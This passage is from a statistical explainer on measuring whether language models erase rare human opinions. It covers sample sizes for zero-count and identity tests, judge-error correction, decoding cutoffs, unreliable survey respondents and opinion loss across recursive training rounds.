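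The advantage of the zero-count test over Jensen-Shannon divergence grows with the number of options. When a model matches people, the measured divergence still averages about (k − 1)/8n nats for k options and n answers. With 300 options and 1,000 answers, that is 0.037 nats, and it varies between samples by about 0.003. Erasing a view with a human share of 1 percent adds 0.0035 nats, which is barely larger than that variation. The zero-count test for the same view needs 299 answers, or 866 with a Bonferroni correction for 300 options.

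To use any of these distances as a test, a researcher can draw thousands of simulated samples of size n from the human shares, calculate the distance for each one, and set the threshold at the value that only 5 percent of them exceed. A distance can be a poor estimate of the true difference but still work as a test, provided the threshold comes from samples of the same size. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, proved this for total variation in the special case where every option should be equally likely. With fewer answers than options, the measured total variation is far from the true one, but it is still noticeably smaller when the options are equally likely than when they are not. A test that compares it with a threshold needs the fewest samples possible, up to a constant factor.

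### Why general tests need more answers

Computer scientists call the general problem identity testing. A tester knows one distribution, such as the human shares, and has samples from another. The tester must decide whether the two are the same or differ by at least ε in total variation. For k options, the worst case requires a number of samples proportional to

√k / ε².

The zero-count test needs about 3/ε answers to detect the loss of an opinion with share ε. A general test needs more because it has to detect any change of size ε, including a shift between two popular answers. Suppose a model says "completely" 51 percent of the time instead of 50. Chance moves the measured figure by about half a point even in 10,000 answers, so detecting the shift with 80 percent power takes about 15,500 answers. But if a view with a share of 1 percent disappears, the expected count in 300 answers falls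 from 3 to 0, and the new count doesn't vary by chance.

The general test does have a small advantage when a researcher needs near-certainty. Running a test repeatedly and taking the majority verdict multiplies the sample by a factor proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the acceptable risk of error. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the best identity tests need only a number of samples proportional to

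(√(k ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

So when there are many options, reducing δ from 5 percent to 0.005 percent, as in the Bonferroni example, multiplies the required sample size by about 1.8 instead of 3.3.

Some general tests gain power by giving less weight to rare answers. According to *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* (Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2017), traditional tests such as chi-square can have poor power when there are many categories. This can happen because chi-square divides each squared difference between the observed and expected counts by the expected count, so the rarest options produce most of the random variation. If one person in 100,000 chooses an option, the expected count in 1,000 answers is 0.01, and a single such answer adds (1 − 0.01)²/0.01 ≈ 98 to the statistic.

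Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials*, propose a truncated chi-square test. It subtracts the observed count from each squared difference between observed and expected counts, so a single stray answer adds almost nothing. It also never divides by a share smaller than 1/k, where k is the number of options. With five options, the smallest divisor is 0.2, so an erased view held by 1 percent of people has a twentieth of the weight it has in Pearson's version.

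The sample an identity test needs also depends on the human shares themselves. If five of 1,000 options account for nearly all answers, the problem is closer to one with five options. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, designed a test whose sample size adapts in this way. It measures the difference by Σ|p − q|, which is twice the total variation, and works as follows:

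1. Sort the options by human share and set aside the most popular one.
2. Set aside the least popular options too, as long as their combined share is at most ε/8.
3. For each remaining option, calculate ((X − np)² − X)/p^(2/3), where X is the number of times it appears in n answers. Report a difference if the sum is above a threshold.
4. Count how often the least popular options appear in total. Report a difference if the count exceeds 3εn/16.

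The fourth step checks only whether the rarest options appear too often, so it cannot detect their disappearance. For B, Σ|p − q| is 0.12, so a researcher who chose ε = 0.12 would set aside options that make up at most 1.5 percent of answers, which includes "not at all". The test can still detect B, because "not much" is among the remaining options and "somewhat" is too common. The test is designed to ignore the rarest opinions because they cannot by themselves produce a difference as large as ε.

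Choosing a smaller ε brings the rarest opinion back into the third step but requires many more answers. Suppose a model has lost only "not at all" and says "completely" instead, so Σ|p − q| is 0.02. With ε = 0.02, the sum in the third step would need about 1,760 answers to reach the published threshold on average, compared with 299 for the zero-count test. Valiant and Valiant chose their constants to make a proof work, so a version with tuned constants might need fewer answers.

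They also proved that, for most distributions, no test can detect every difference of size ε with far fewer samples. In *Open Problem*, Canonne (2024) points out that their upper and lower limits on the sample size can be arbitrarily far apart for some distributions. He offers 200 Australian dollars for a formula that closes the gap.

Identity testing needs more samples when both lists of shares are estimated from samples. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, showed that the number needed from each source is proportional to the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε². The increase is small for a question with five answers, but it matters for free text with thousands of possible opinions.

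Extra model answers can partly make up for a small survey. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2016) gives formulas for this trade-off. With 10,000 possible opinions and ε = 0.25, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 2,900 answers from each source, or 1,600 from people and 10,000 from the model. Collecting more than 10,000 model answers does not further reduce the number of people needed.

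No model matches people exactly, so with enough answers an identity test will reject every model, even one that is off by a fraction of a point. A tolerant test is designed to ignore differences below ε₁ and detect those above ε₂. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that the number of extra answers needed depends on ε₁/ε₂² rather than ε₁/ε₂. For 100 options and ε₂ = 0.2, their formula gives 250 answers with no tolerance and 875 if the test has to ignore differences of up to 0.1, again leaving out constants and logarithms. For a single opinion, the researcher doesn't have to define a tolerance separately, because they already have to state a floor.

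### Many small losses

A model might express hundreds of rare opinions slightly less often than people do, without clearly losing any one of them. Suppose 5 of 1,000 respondents hold a view and none of 1,000 model answers expresses it. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur 6 percent of the time, so the result isn't significant even before a Bonferroni correction. But if far more views showed such a split than chance would explain, the combined evidence would be strong.

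Higher criticism is a test for this situation. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, adapted it to two tables of counts, which here would list how many respondents and how many model answers expressed each of N opinions. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each opinion, add the two counts. If the tables are the same size and the shares are equal, each instance is like the toss of a fair coin that decides which table it belongs to. The P-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If the tables differ in size, the coin is biased accordingly.
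2. Sort the P-values from smallest to largest. Call the i-th one π(i).
3. For each i up to 5 or 10 percent of N, calculate √N × (i/N − π(i)) / √(π(i)(1 − π(i))).
4. Take the largest result and compare it with the value that only 5 percent of samples would exceed if the two tables had the same underlying shares.

The third step checks whether there are more small P-values than chance would produce. Among 1,000 opinions with no real differences, about 10 should have a P-value below 0.01. If 30 do, the formula gives √1,000 × (0.03 − 0.01)/√(0.01 × 0.99) = 6.4, so the excess is 6.4 standard deviations. A Bonferroni correction would detect a difference only if at least one P-value was below 0.00005.

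The researcher doesn't have to know in advance which opinions might differ or how many there are. For this reason, *Critical biblical studies via word frequency analysis* (2024) used the method to compare the authorship of texts without first choosing telltale words.

Higher criticism does better than Bonferroni when enough opinions have changed. Donoho and Kipnis studied the limit of very large tables, so their figures are only a rough guide to a real survey. When all counts are high, higher criticism has an advantage if at least about N^(1/4) of the N opinions changed, which is 10 out of 10,000. Below that number, the smallest P-value contains all the useful evidence, so Bonferroni does just as well. When counts are low, as they are for rare views, the advantage extends down to about two changed opinions in 10,000. If the changes are both too few and too small, higher criticism has no power.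 *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2021) derives the limits of the region where this happens.

A significant result shows that the tables differ, but not which opinions changed. The standard P-value can also be small because some opinions appear too often in the model's outputs. A researcher interested only in losses can use one-sided P-values, which are small only when the model's count is too low.

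### Repeated prompts

All these sample sizes assume independent answers. Panels that reuse a limited number of persona prompts, as Doudkin's did, do not meet this assumption.

Suppose 1 percent of possible personas always answer "not at all" and the rest never do. A researcher who asks 500 different personas once each has a 0.7 percent chance of missing that answer. Asking 100 personas five times each also produces 500 answers, but the chance of missing it is 37 percent, the same as if each of the 100 were asked once.

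In less extreme cases, survey statisticians use the effective sample size,

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If ρ is 0, every answer counts in full. If ρ is 1, only the number of prompts matters. For 300 answers from 60 prompts with ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 300/3 = 100, so the zero-count test can rule out a share of about 3 percent but not 1 percent. More repetition would not help much. However many answers the researcher collected from those 60 prompts, the effective sample size would stay below 60/0.5 = 120.

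Sending a model the same prompt many times gives independent answers, provided the decoding setting allows them to vary and the service doesn't return stored replies. But the result applies only to that prompt. To make a claim about how a model answers a question in general, a researcher has to vary the wording, and the number of different wordings limits the effective sample size.

### Shares too small to sample

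Measuring a share q to within about 10 percent of its value takes roughly 100/q answers, because the opinion has to appear about 100 times. That is 10,000 answers for a share of 1 percent but 100 billion for one in a billion. Few studies of opinion need to measure shares that small. If 1 percent of people hold a view and its model share is one in a million, the view has already disappeared by any sensible floor. But Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so even a one-in-a-million output could occur thousands of times daily.

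When a model answers with a single letter, a researcher with access to its probabilities can read the share of each option directly. The probability of a fixed sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. These probabilities have to be calculated after any top-k or top-p cutoff, or they will show a small positive share for an answer that users can never receive. In free text, an opinion has too many possible wordings to add up all their probabilities, so researchers have developed ways to sample the rare ones efficiently.

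Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that expresses the opinion more often. To correct for the alteration, it weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the altered model express the opinion, and those 200 have an average weight of 0.00005. The estimated share of the original model's answers that express it is 200 × 0.00005/1,000, or one in 100,000. Direct sampling would require about a million answers to get ten that express the opinion.

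The estimate is unreliable if the altered model rarely uses some wording that is relatively common in the original. Answers with that wording get enormous weights, and if none appear in the sample, the estimate is too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the altered model to produce the rare event while monitoring how uneven the weights became. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one type of event, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training. The estimates were still rough, however. For the rarest events on the smaller model, with 128 answers per estimate, the 95th-percentile error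 averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

Liu and colleagues' method leaves the model unaltered. It starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals, and copies those that seem to be heading towards the rare event. Suppose 10 of 1,000 half-written answers express doubts about vaccines. Each answer starts with a weight of 0.001, so these 10 have a total weight of 0.01. The method replaces them with 500 copies weighted 0.00002 each, which keeps the total at 0.01, and keeps fewer of the other 990 to make room. If 5 of the 500 copies go on to reject all vaccines and no other answer does, the estimated share is 5 × 0.00002, or 0.01 percent. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the researcher groups the half-written answers, although poor grouping makes it noisier. Researchers can also reuse the same answers with a different definition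 of the event, which helps when they disagree about what counts as expressing an opinion.

A third approach edits complete answers. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut a text at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version using a rule that favours unusual texts. They used this method to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. The method works best when a score measures how close a text is to the rare event. Yang and colleagues applied it to events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000 and never found one.

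An estimator that finds no examples returns zero, which for an opinion would mean reporting a complete disappearance. Common ways of scoring estimators break down at that point, because they take the logarithm of the estimate or divide by it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite. For a true share q and an estimate x, the penalty is

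∫ (t − q) / (t + c)^α dt, from t = q to t = x,

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They multiply the result by q^(α−2), so that being wrong by a factor of ten costs about the same at every level of rarity. The expected penalty is lowest for an honest estimate. The exponent α sets which kind of error costs more, as the table shows for a negligible c.

| α | Penalty for an estimate ten times too low | Penalty for an estimate ten times too high |
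| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |

A researcher who wants to avoid falsely reporting that an opinion has disappeared should choose α above 1.5, which penalizes low estimates more, while one who is more worried about overlooking a loss should choose α below 1.5. With α = 2 and c equal to a thousandth of the true share, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 993, which is severe but still allows comparison with other estimators.

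Parulekar and Liu estimated how often, over random inputs, a particular token would be the top choice of three small models, with one, two and four layers. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps, much as a one-in-a-million event might consist of six successive one-in-ten events. Whether it did better than the best earlier method depended on α, which sets the relative penalties for low and high estimates. With roughly equal penalties, their method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When low estimates were penalized much more than high ones, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

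## Errors in reading model answers and in the human survey

The sample sizes above assume that a researcher can tell which opinion each model answer expresses and that the survey measures people's views correctly. An error of one or two percentage points hardly matters for a common opinion, but for a view that one person in a hundred holds, it can make the view seem to disappear or hide its actual disappearance.

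### Option probabilities, counted answers and stated percentages

The probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters describe one step of its output, before any decoding rule applies. Counts of the answers it generates show what users would receive under the same settings. Percentages the model writes in its output may not match the probabilities or the counts.

A model's sampled answers can differ greatly from the distribution it gives when asked to state one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose among five options with probabilities of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent. It gave the same option all 200 times. When they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, on a similar set of tasks, the total variation from the target was never above 0.05. They then had GPT-4o play 100 survey respondents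 on each of 100 OpinionQA questions. The distribution of its answers had an average total variation of 0.46 from Pew's figures, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o stated the percentages directly.

Other comparisons mostly gave similar results. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that GPT-4's average total variation was 0.550 with option probabilities, 0.278 when the model wrote out 30 draws, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, better than the option probabilities. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods using 32 million simulated answers from ten open models. Stated percentages matched demographic groups well on all four surveys, while option probabilities often did worse. On US social attitudes, *When Synthetic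 Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.011 to 0.023 for stated percentages and 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers.

Stated percentages are not always more accurate than sampled answers. *BehaviorBench* found that models trained on behavioural data did better when sampled, and one of them ranked second when sampled but last when stating percentages. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Sample What You Say* that the probabilities a small Qwen model wrote out were as wrong as its sampled answers.

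These averaged scores show little about rare views, where the readings can differ most. Jang and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions concentrated their answers on one option, and that in one model family the problem grew at every stage of that training. Suppose such training sharpens the vaccine shares P as much as a temperature of 0.25 would. "Completely" would rise from 50 to 88 percent, while "not at all" would fall from 1 percent to about one in 7 million. The model might still write "1 percent" when asked, because a small number is no harder to write than a large one. A researcher who relied on stated percentages would then conclude that the view had survived, although users would almost never see it.

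A model can also give a rare outcome far too much probability. When Arabi and colleagues described a coin that lands heads 0.5 percent of the time, the Qwen model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent. Training it to match stated distributions lowered this to 4.1 percent, still about eight times the target.

To find out whether users will encounter a view, a researcher should count how often it appears in answers sampled under the users' settings. Asking the model what percentage of people hold the view is a useful second measurement. If the model's estimate is plausible but the view never appears in its answers, the model has some information about the view, and a different prompt may bring it out.

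Option probabilities need a check for missing data. As Ahnert and colleagues note, many services return only the most likely tokens (20 for OpenAI), so the probability of an option outside that list is unknown, not zero. With open models, a researcher can avoid the problem by restricting the output to the valid options. Long lists of options are harder to handle, and *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* estimates that reading the probabilities of 300 airport codes would take 300 to 900 model runs per distribution.

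### Zeros that come from decoding

Temperature affects which answers top-p sampling removes. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the usual cutoffs are between 0.9 and 0.95. The table shows which vaccine answers remain possible if a model's internal probabilities equal P and the software applies the temperature before the cutoff.

| Temperature | Top-p 0.9 | Top-p 0.95 |
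| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Two most popular | Three most popular |
| 1 | Three most popular | Four most popular |
| 2 | Four most popular | All five |

At a cutoff of 0.95, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 eliminates "not much".

These zeros are real disappearances if users get the same settings, but false alarms if the cutoff applies only in the researcher's experiment. A researcher can apply a cutoff by accident because a software library's defaults may add one to what looks like plain temperature sampling, as Garcés Arias and colleagues point out. Researchers can address this by recording every decoding setting and repeating the test at a temperature of 1 with all cutoffs off. If a view reappears, the decoding settings had removed it even though the model still gave it some probability.

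Turning off the cutoff does not necessarily make answers worse. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) found that, for models whose accuracy held up at high temperatures, no cutoff method improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1. Cutoffs helped other models, but only at higher temperatures than deployed systems normally use. A gentler option is a probability floor, which removes only tokens below a fixed probability, such as 0.03 percent. In tests by Garcés Arias and colleagues, that floor excluded 4.2 percent of the tokens human writers had chosen, while top-p sampling at 0.9 excluded 8.8 percent. At a temperature of 1, the floor would keep all five vaccine answers.

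Raising the temperature does little to help a model that has collapsed onto one answer. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the top option was over a million times as likely as the next one. Even at a temperature of 2, the highest the service allowed, the top option would still be about 1,100 times as likely. When Arabi and colleagues used the right answers to choose the best temperature for each target, the error fell by only 19 percent.

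### Option order and refusals

Models often favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Ahnert and colleagues asked each question in four versions, with the options as text or letters and in the original or reversed order. For the largest models, agreement between versions (where 1 is perfect) was 0.74 when the model had to pick a valid option and 0.27 when the researchers read the answer from the probabilities of the model's first token.

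Randomizing the order makes answers more varied. When Jang and colleagues varied the order, the wording and the placement of the persona description, the average total variation distance from Pew's figures fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Varying temperature and top-p reduced the distance by less than a fifth as much.

But random ordering can also make a lost view seem to be present. Suppose a model never chooses "not at all" for its content, but in 5 percent of its answers it picks whichever option comes first. With five options in random order, "not at all" comes first a fifth of the time, so it makes up 1 percent of the answers, the same as its share among human answers. The researcher can detect this by counting answers separately for each position. "Not at all" would make up 5 percent of answers when listed first and none otherwise.

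Refusals can also make results depend on the answer format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) asked three models the same questions as multiple choice, agreement scales and free text. The format changed the results substantially, partly because models could refuse in free text, while multiple choice pushed them to select an option. A model might therefore choose a sensitive view on a questionnaire as often as people do, but refuse to express it in conversation.

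Whether refusals are counted also affects the sample size. Suppose 30 of 299 replies are refusals. If the model share is a fraction of all replies, the refusals count as replies without the view and the zero-count test still works. If the share is a fraction of substantive answers, only 269 remain, too few to rule out a share of 1 percent at the usual 5 percent level. Researchers should report refusals and unreadable replies separately, because the replies left after dropping them can be very unrepresentative. In the study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 85 percent of one small model's stated distributions on the World Values Survey were invalid.

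### False positives in coded text

Researchers usually use a classifier, often another language model, to count opinions in thousands of free-text answers. The classifier's sensitivity is the fraction it flags among answers that express a given view. Its specificity is the fraction it leaves unflagged among answers that do not express that view.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, and a model expresses a view in 1 percent of its answers. Of 10,000 answers, 100 express the view, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 2 percent of the other 9,900, which is 198. The total is 288 flagged answers, a coded rate of 2.88 percent, and more than two thirds of them are mistakes. If the view disappears, the judge still flags 200 answers, or 2.00 percent.

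The zero-count test no longer works, because the judge would flag about six of 299 answers from a model that had lost the view. The researcher instead has to distinguish a flag rate of 2.00 percent from one of 2.88 percent. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss, this takes about 2,000 answers, even if the researcher knows the judge's error rates exactly.

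The standard correction for a judge's errors is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways an answer can receive a flag:

coded rate = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (coded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

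In the example, a coded rate of 2.88 percent becomes 0.0088/0.88, or 1 percent, and a coded rate of 2.00 percent becomes zero.

Many evaluations skip this step and report the raw rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows the resulting bias with an example judge that accepts 30 percent of incorrect answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. A model that was always wrong would score 30 percent, and one that was always right would score 90 percent. The paper recommends reporting the corrected figure with a confidence interval.

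### When the correction fails

The correction depends on accurate error rates, and for rare views the corrected share is very sensitive to the judge's specificity. Suppose the researcher assumes a specificity of 98 percent. If it is really 97 percent, a model that has lost the view has a coded rate of 3 percent and a corrected share of 1.1 percent, so the view seems intact. If it is really 99 percent, a model that still expresses the view in 1 percent of its answers has a coded rate of 1.89 percent and a slightly negative corrected share, so the view seems to have disappeared.

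Estimating a false-positive rate of 2 percent to within half a point requires people to label about 3,000 answers that do not express the view. Real calibration sets are often much smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether paired comments from different reviewers were similar. The calibration set had 164 pairs, and the judge wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a false-positive rate of 3.2 percent with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 9 percent. The study handled this uncertainty well for its own purpose by redrawing both the data and the error rates 10,000 times to calculate its confidence intervals. It also set the corrected share to zero whenever the coded rate was below 3.2 percent. For a rare opinion, a zero produced by this rule would be evidence of disappearance only if the interval also excluded shares above the researcher's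 floor.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can rank two models in the wrong order when they share one calibration. Suppose the judge's specificity is 98 percent on the first model's answers and 97 percent on the second's, perhaps because the second writes more ambiguously. Suppose also that the first model expresses a rare view in 1 percent of its answers and the second never expresses it. If the researcher uses 98 percent for both, the corrected shares are 1.0 and 1.1 percent, so the model that lost the view appears to express it more often. Each model therefore needs its own calibration set.

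The paper also notes that the variance of the correction grows as the square of 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1). Halving that sum from 0.88 to 0.44 doubles the margin of error. The correction is useless if the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent where people had confirmed 23.

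For a single rare view, it usually takes less work to have a person read every flagged answer, which removes the false positives. If the judge flags 90 percent of the answers that express the view, a model that expresses it 1 percent of the time yields confirmed examples in 0.9 percent of its answers. If none turns up in 332 answers, the researcher can reject a share of 1 percent at the 5 percent level. The judge then codes 332 answers instead of 2,000, and a person reads only about seven to ten flagged ones. The calculation depends on the judge's sensitivity, which the researcher can test on answers known to express the view, such as the written comments of survey respondents who hold it.

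### How precisely a survey measures a small minority

If 10 of 1,000 randomly chosen respondents hold a view, the estimated human share is 1 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. If 0.6 percent of the model's answers express that view, the model could therefore be expressing it only a third as often as people hold it, or slightly more often than they do.

Weighting can widen the interval. If two of 1,000 respondents hold a view and one has a weight of 5 because their group is underrepresented, the view's share rises from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, and most of that share comes from one person. The effective number of respondents is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each respondent's weight. If weighting reduces 1,000 respondents to an effective 667, the interval for a 1 percent view widens to about 0.5 to 2.1 percent.

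An overall distance can hide the effect of weighting on a rare opinion. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that weights moved the human answers in their two surveys by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of at most 0.0003, which is a good reason to ignore weights when comparing whole distributions. But if weighting raised a view from 1 to 1.4 percent on a question, it would produce a divergence of only about 0.00024 bits.

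Opinions within subgroups are even harder to estimate. Wu and Bodhwani note that each further division, such as age by gender by religion, may leave far fewer respondents. In a survey of 1,000 people, a religious minority that makes up 2 percent of the country has about 20 members. If 8 of them hold a view, the estimate is 40 percent, with an interval from 22 to 61 percent. If none of them holds it, the group's true share could still be nearly 14 percent. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by interviewing extra members of the group or combining several surveys that asked the same question.

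### Minorities that do not exist

A larger sample doesn't help if some respondents answer untruthfully. In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. The result was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). The poll was opt-in, a type that recruits people online and often pays them. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* reports that very few young people denied the Holocaust when Pew Research Center asked its own panel, which it recruits by random sampling. If the first poll were used as the benchmark, a language model that never denied the Holocaust would appear to omit a view held by a fifth of young Americans.

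Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, measured bogus answers in a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 percent said they used a social media platform that Pew had invented. In all, 18 percent gave at least one of four virtually impossible answers. In an earlier Pew opt-in survey, 12 percent of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24 percent of respondents who said they were Hispanic.

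Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared six online sources in more than 60,000 interviews. It classed about 4 to 7 percent of respondents in widely used opt-in sources as bogus and found that they tended to choose positive answers rather than answer at random. If 5 percent of respondents are bogus and half of them say yes to a statement nobody believes, the survey shows a minority of 2.5 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for a judge's false positives. Because bogus respondents favor positive answers, views expressed by agreeing with a statement are more likely to be inflated than views expressed by disagreeing.

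Responses written by AI could be harder to spot. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) includes the abstract of a paper by the political scientist Sean Westwood, who built an automated respondent and argues that a coherent answer no longer shows that a human wrote it. His work shows that AI can produce such answers but doesn't measure how often this happens in real surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific funded the study and built its detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue in a reply to Westwood that the AI threat is overstated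 but that survey contamination in general is substantial.

Automated respondents could make a minority view look rarer or more common than it is. If 16 percent of responses came from programs that always gave typical answers, a view held by 1 percent of real respondents would appear in only 0.84 percent of responses. An operator could also instruct the programs to express an unusual view, which would then appear in the survey even if no real respondent held it.

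### Separating held views from noise

Repeating a poll with new respondents is a weak check against bogus answers, because the same kind can recur. In Pew's 2023 study, 8 percent of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. In Mercer's later survey, 7 percent said yes to at least 10 of 15.

Asking the same people again is more informative. Suppose 1 percent of a panel of 1,000 hold a view and report it 90 percent of the time, while everyone else reports it by mistake 2 percent of the time. About 29 people report the view in the first wave, and eight or nine of them do so again in the second. If nobody held the view, about 20 would report it in the first wave, but on average only 0.4 would report it twice. This assumes that mistakes are independent. People who say yes to everything will repeat their mistake in both waves,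 and a sincere change of mind will look like a reporting mistake.

A researcher can detect respondents who agree out of habit by asking about the opposite statement later in the survey, since a person who agrees with both has not expressed a clear view. Asking an open question about why respondents hold a view, as the AI interviewer did in the survey about political violence, can distinguish a considered position from a misreading of the question. It can also reveal a sincere view that the answer options described badly.

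Attention checks work unevenly. In Mercer's survey, removing everyone who gave an impossible answer cut the share who said yes to ten or more questions from 7 to 1 percent. Matching respondents to voter records raised that share to 12 percent and removed 64 percent of the sample, including many genuine respondents who had declined to give their name and address. Even the more successful filters increased the survey's overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 election, because bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump.

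Filtering can also remove the minority whose views it is meant to verify. Matching respondents to voter records excludes people who are not registered, so it could remove a view that is common among people who distrust elections. Mercer notes that many attention checks confuse legitimate respondents. Suppose a filter removes 18 percent of all respondents but half of the 1 percent who hold a particular view, perhaps because they read the survey in a second language. The view's share falls to 0.6 percent, and a model that underrepresents the view would look more accurate than it is.

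A filter for careless survey respondents does the most harm when it treats the rare answer itself as a sign of carelessness, because it then removes everyone who gave that answer. The checks should be unrelated to the opinion being measured, and the researcher should choose them before seeing who holds it. Reporting the share of respondents who hold the opinion before and after filtering shows how much the comparison with the model depends on who was removed.

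## Following a rare opinion through successive rounds of training

A reliable survey and an accurate judge show how one version of a model compares with people. But developers keep replacing models with new ones trained partly on text that earlier models wrote or judged, and each such cycle is a training round. Over several rounds, a rare opinion can vanish because a sample happened to leave it out or because the training favoured other answers. These two causes affect the statistics differently and need different remedies.

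### Loss by chance

Suppose a model answers the vaccine question n times, and the next model learns to give each answer exactly as often as it appears among those n. The second model then produces n answers to train a third, and so on, with no new human data. If the first model gives each answer as often as people do and n is 100, there is a 37 percent chance that none of its answers is "not at all". In that case, the second model would never give that answer, so no later model could learn it.

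When the view survives, its share usually changes, because it may appear once, twice or more often among the 100 answers. On average the gains offset the losses, so the expected share is still 1 percent after every round. But the process settles only when one answer has replaced all the others, so "Not at all" must end at either 0 or 100 percent. For its average to stay at 1 percent, it must reach 100 percent in one run out of 100 and disappear in the other 99.

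Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that an answer with a starting share of p eventually disappears with probability 1 − p. They also show that a rare answer's chance of surviving k rounds is close to

1 − exp(−n p g(k)),

where g(1) = 1 and g(k) = 1 − exp(−g(k − 1)). For large k, g(k) is roughly 2/k, so the time it takes to forget an answer grows in proportion to how often the answer appeared in the original data. The table applies the formula to a view that starts at 1 percent.

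| Answers per round | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 10 rounds | Lost after 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 18% | 82% |
| 10,000 | almost never | almost never | 14% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting could take very many rounds when the training set is large. For an opinion, however, n is the number of training texts that take a position on the relevant question, which may be small even in a huge collection.

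The average share of rare views can stay the same while most of them disappear. Suppose a researcher follows 1,000 questions, each with one view that starts at 1 percent, and each round uses 100 answers per question. After ten rounds, about 840 of the views have vanished and the other 160 have grown to about 6 percent on average. The mean share is still about 1 percent, so the mean retained share (current share divided by starting share) is still about 1, but the median retained share is 0. Aggregate distances grow, but mostly because the popular answers also drift.

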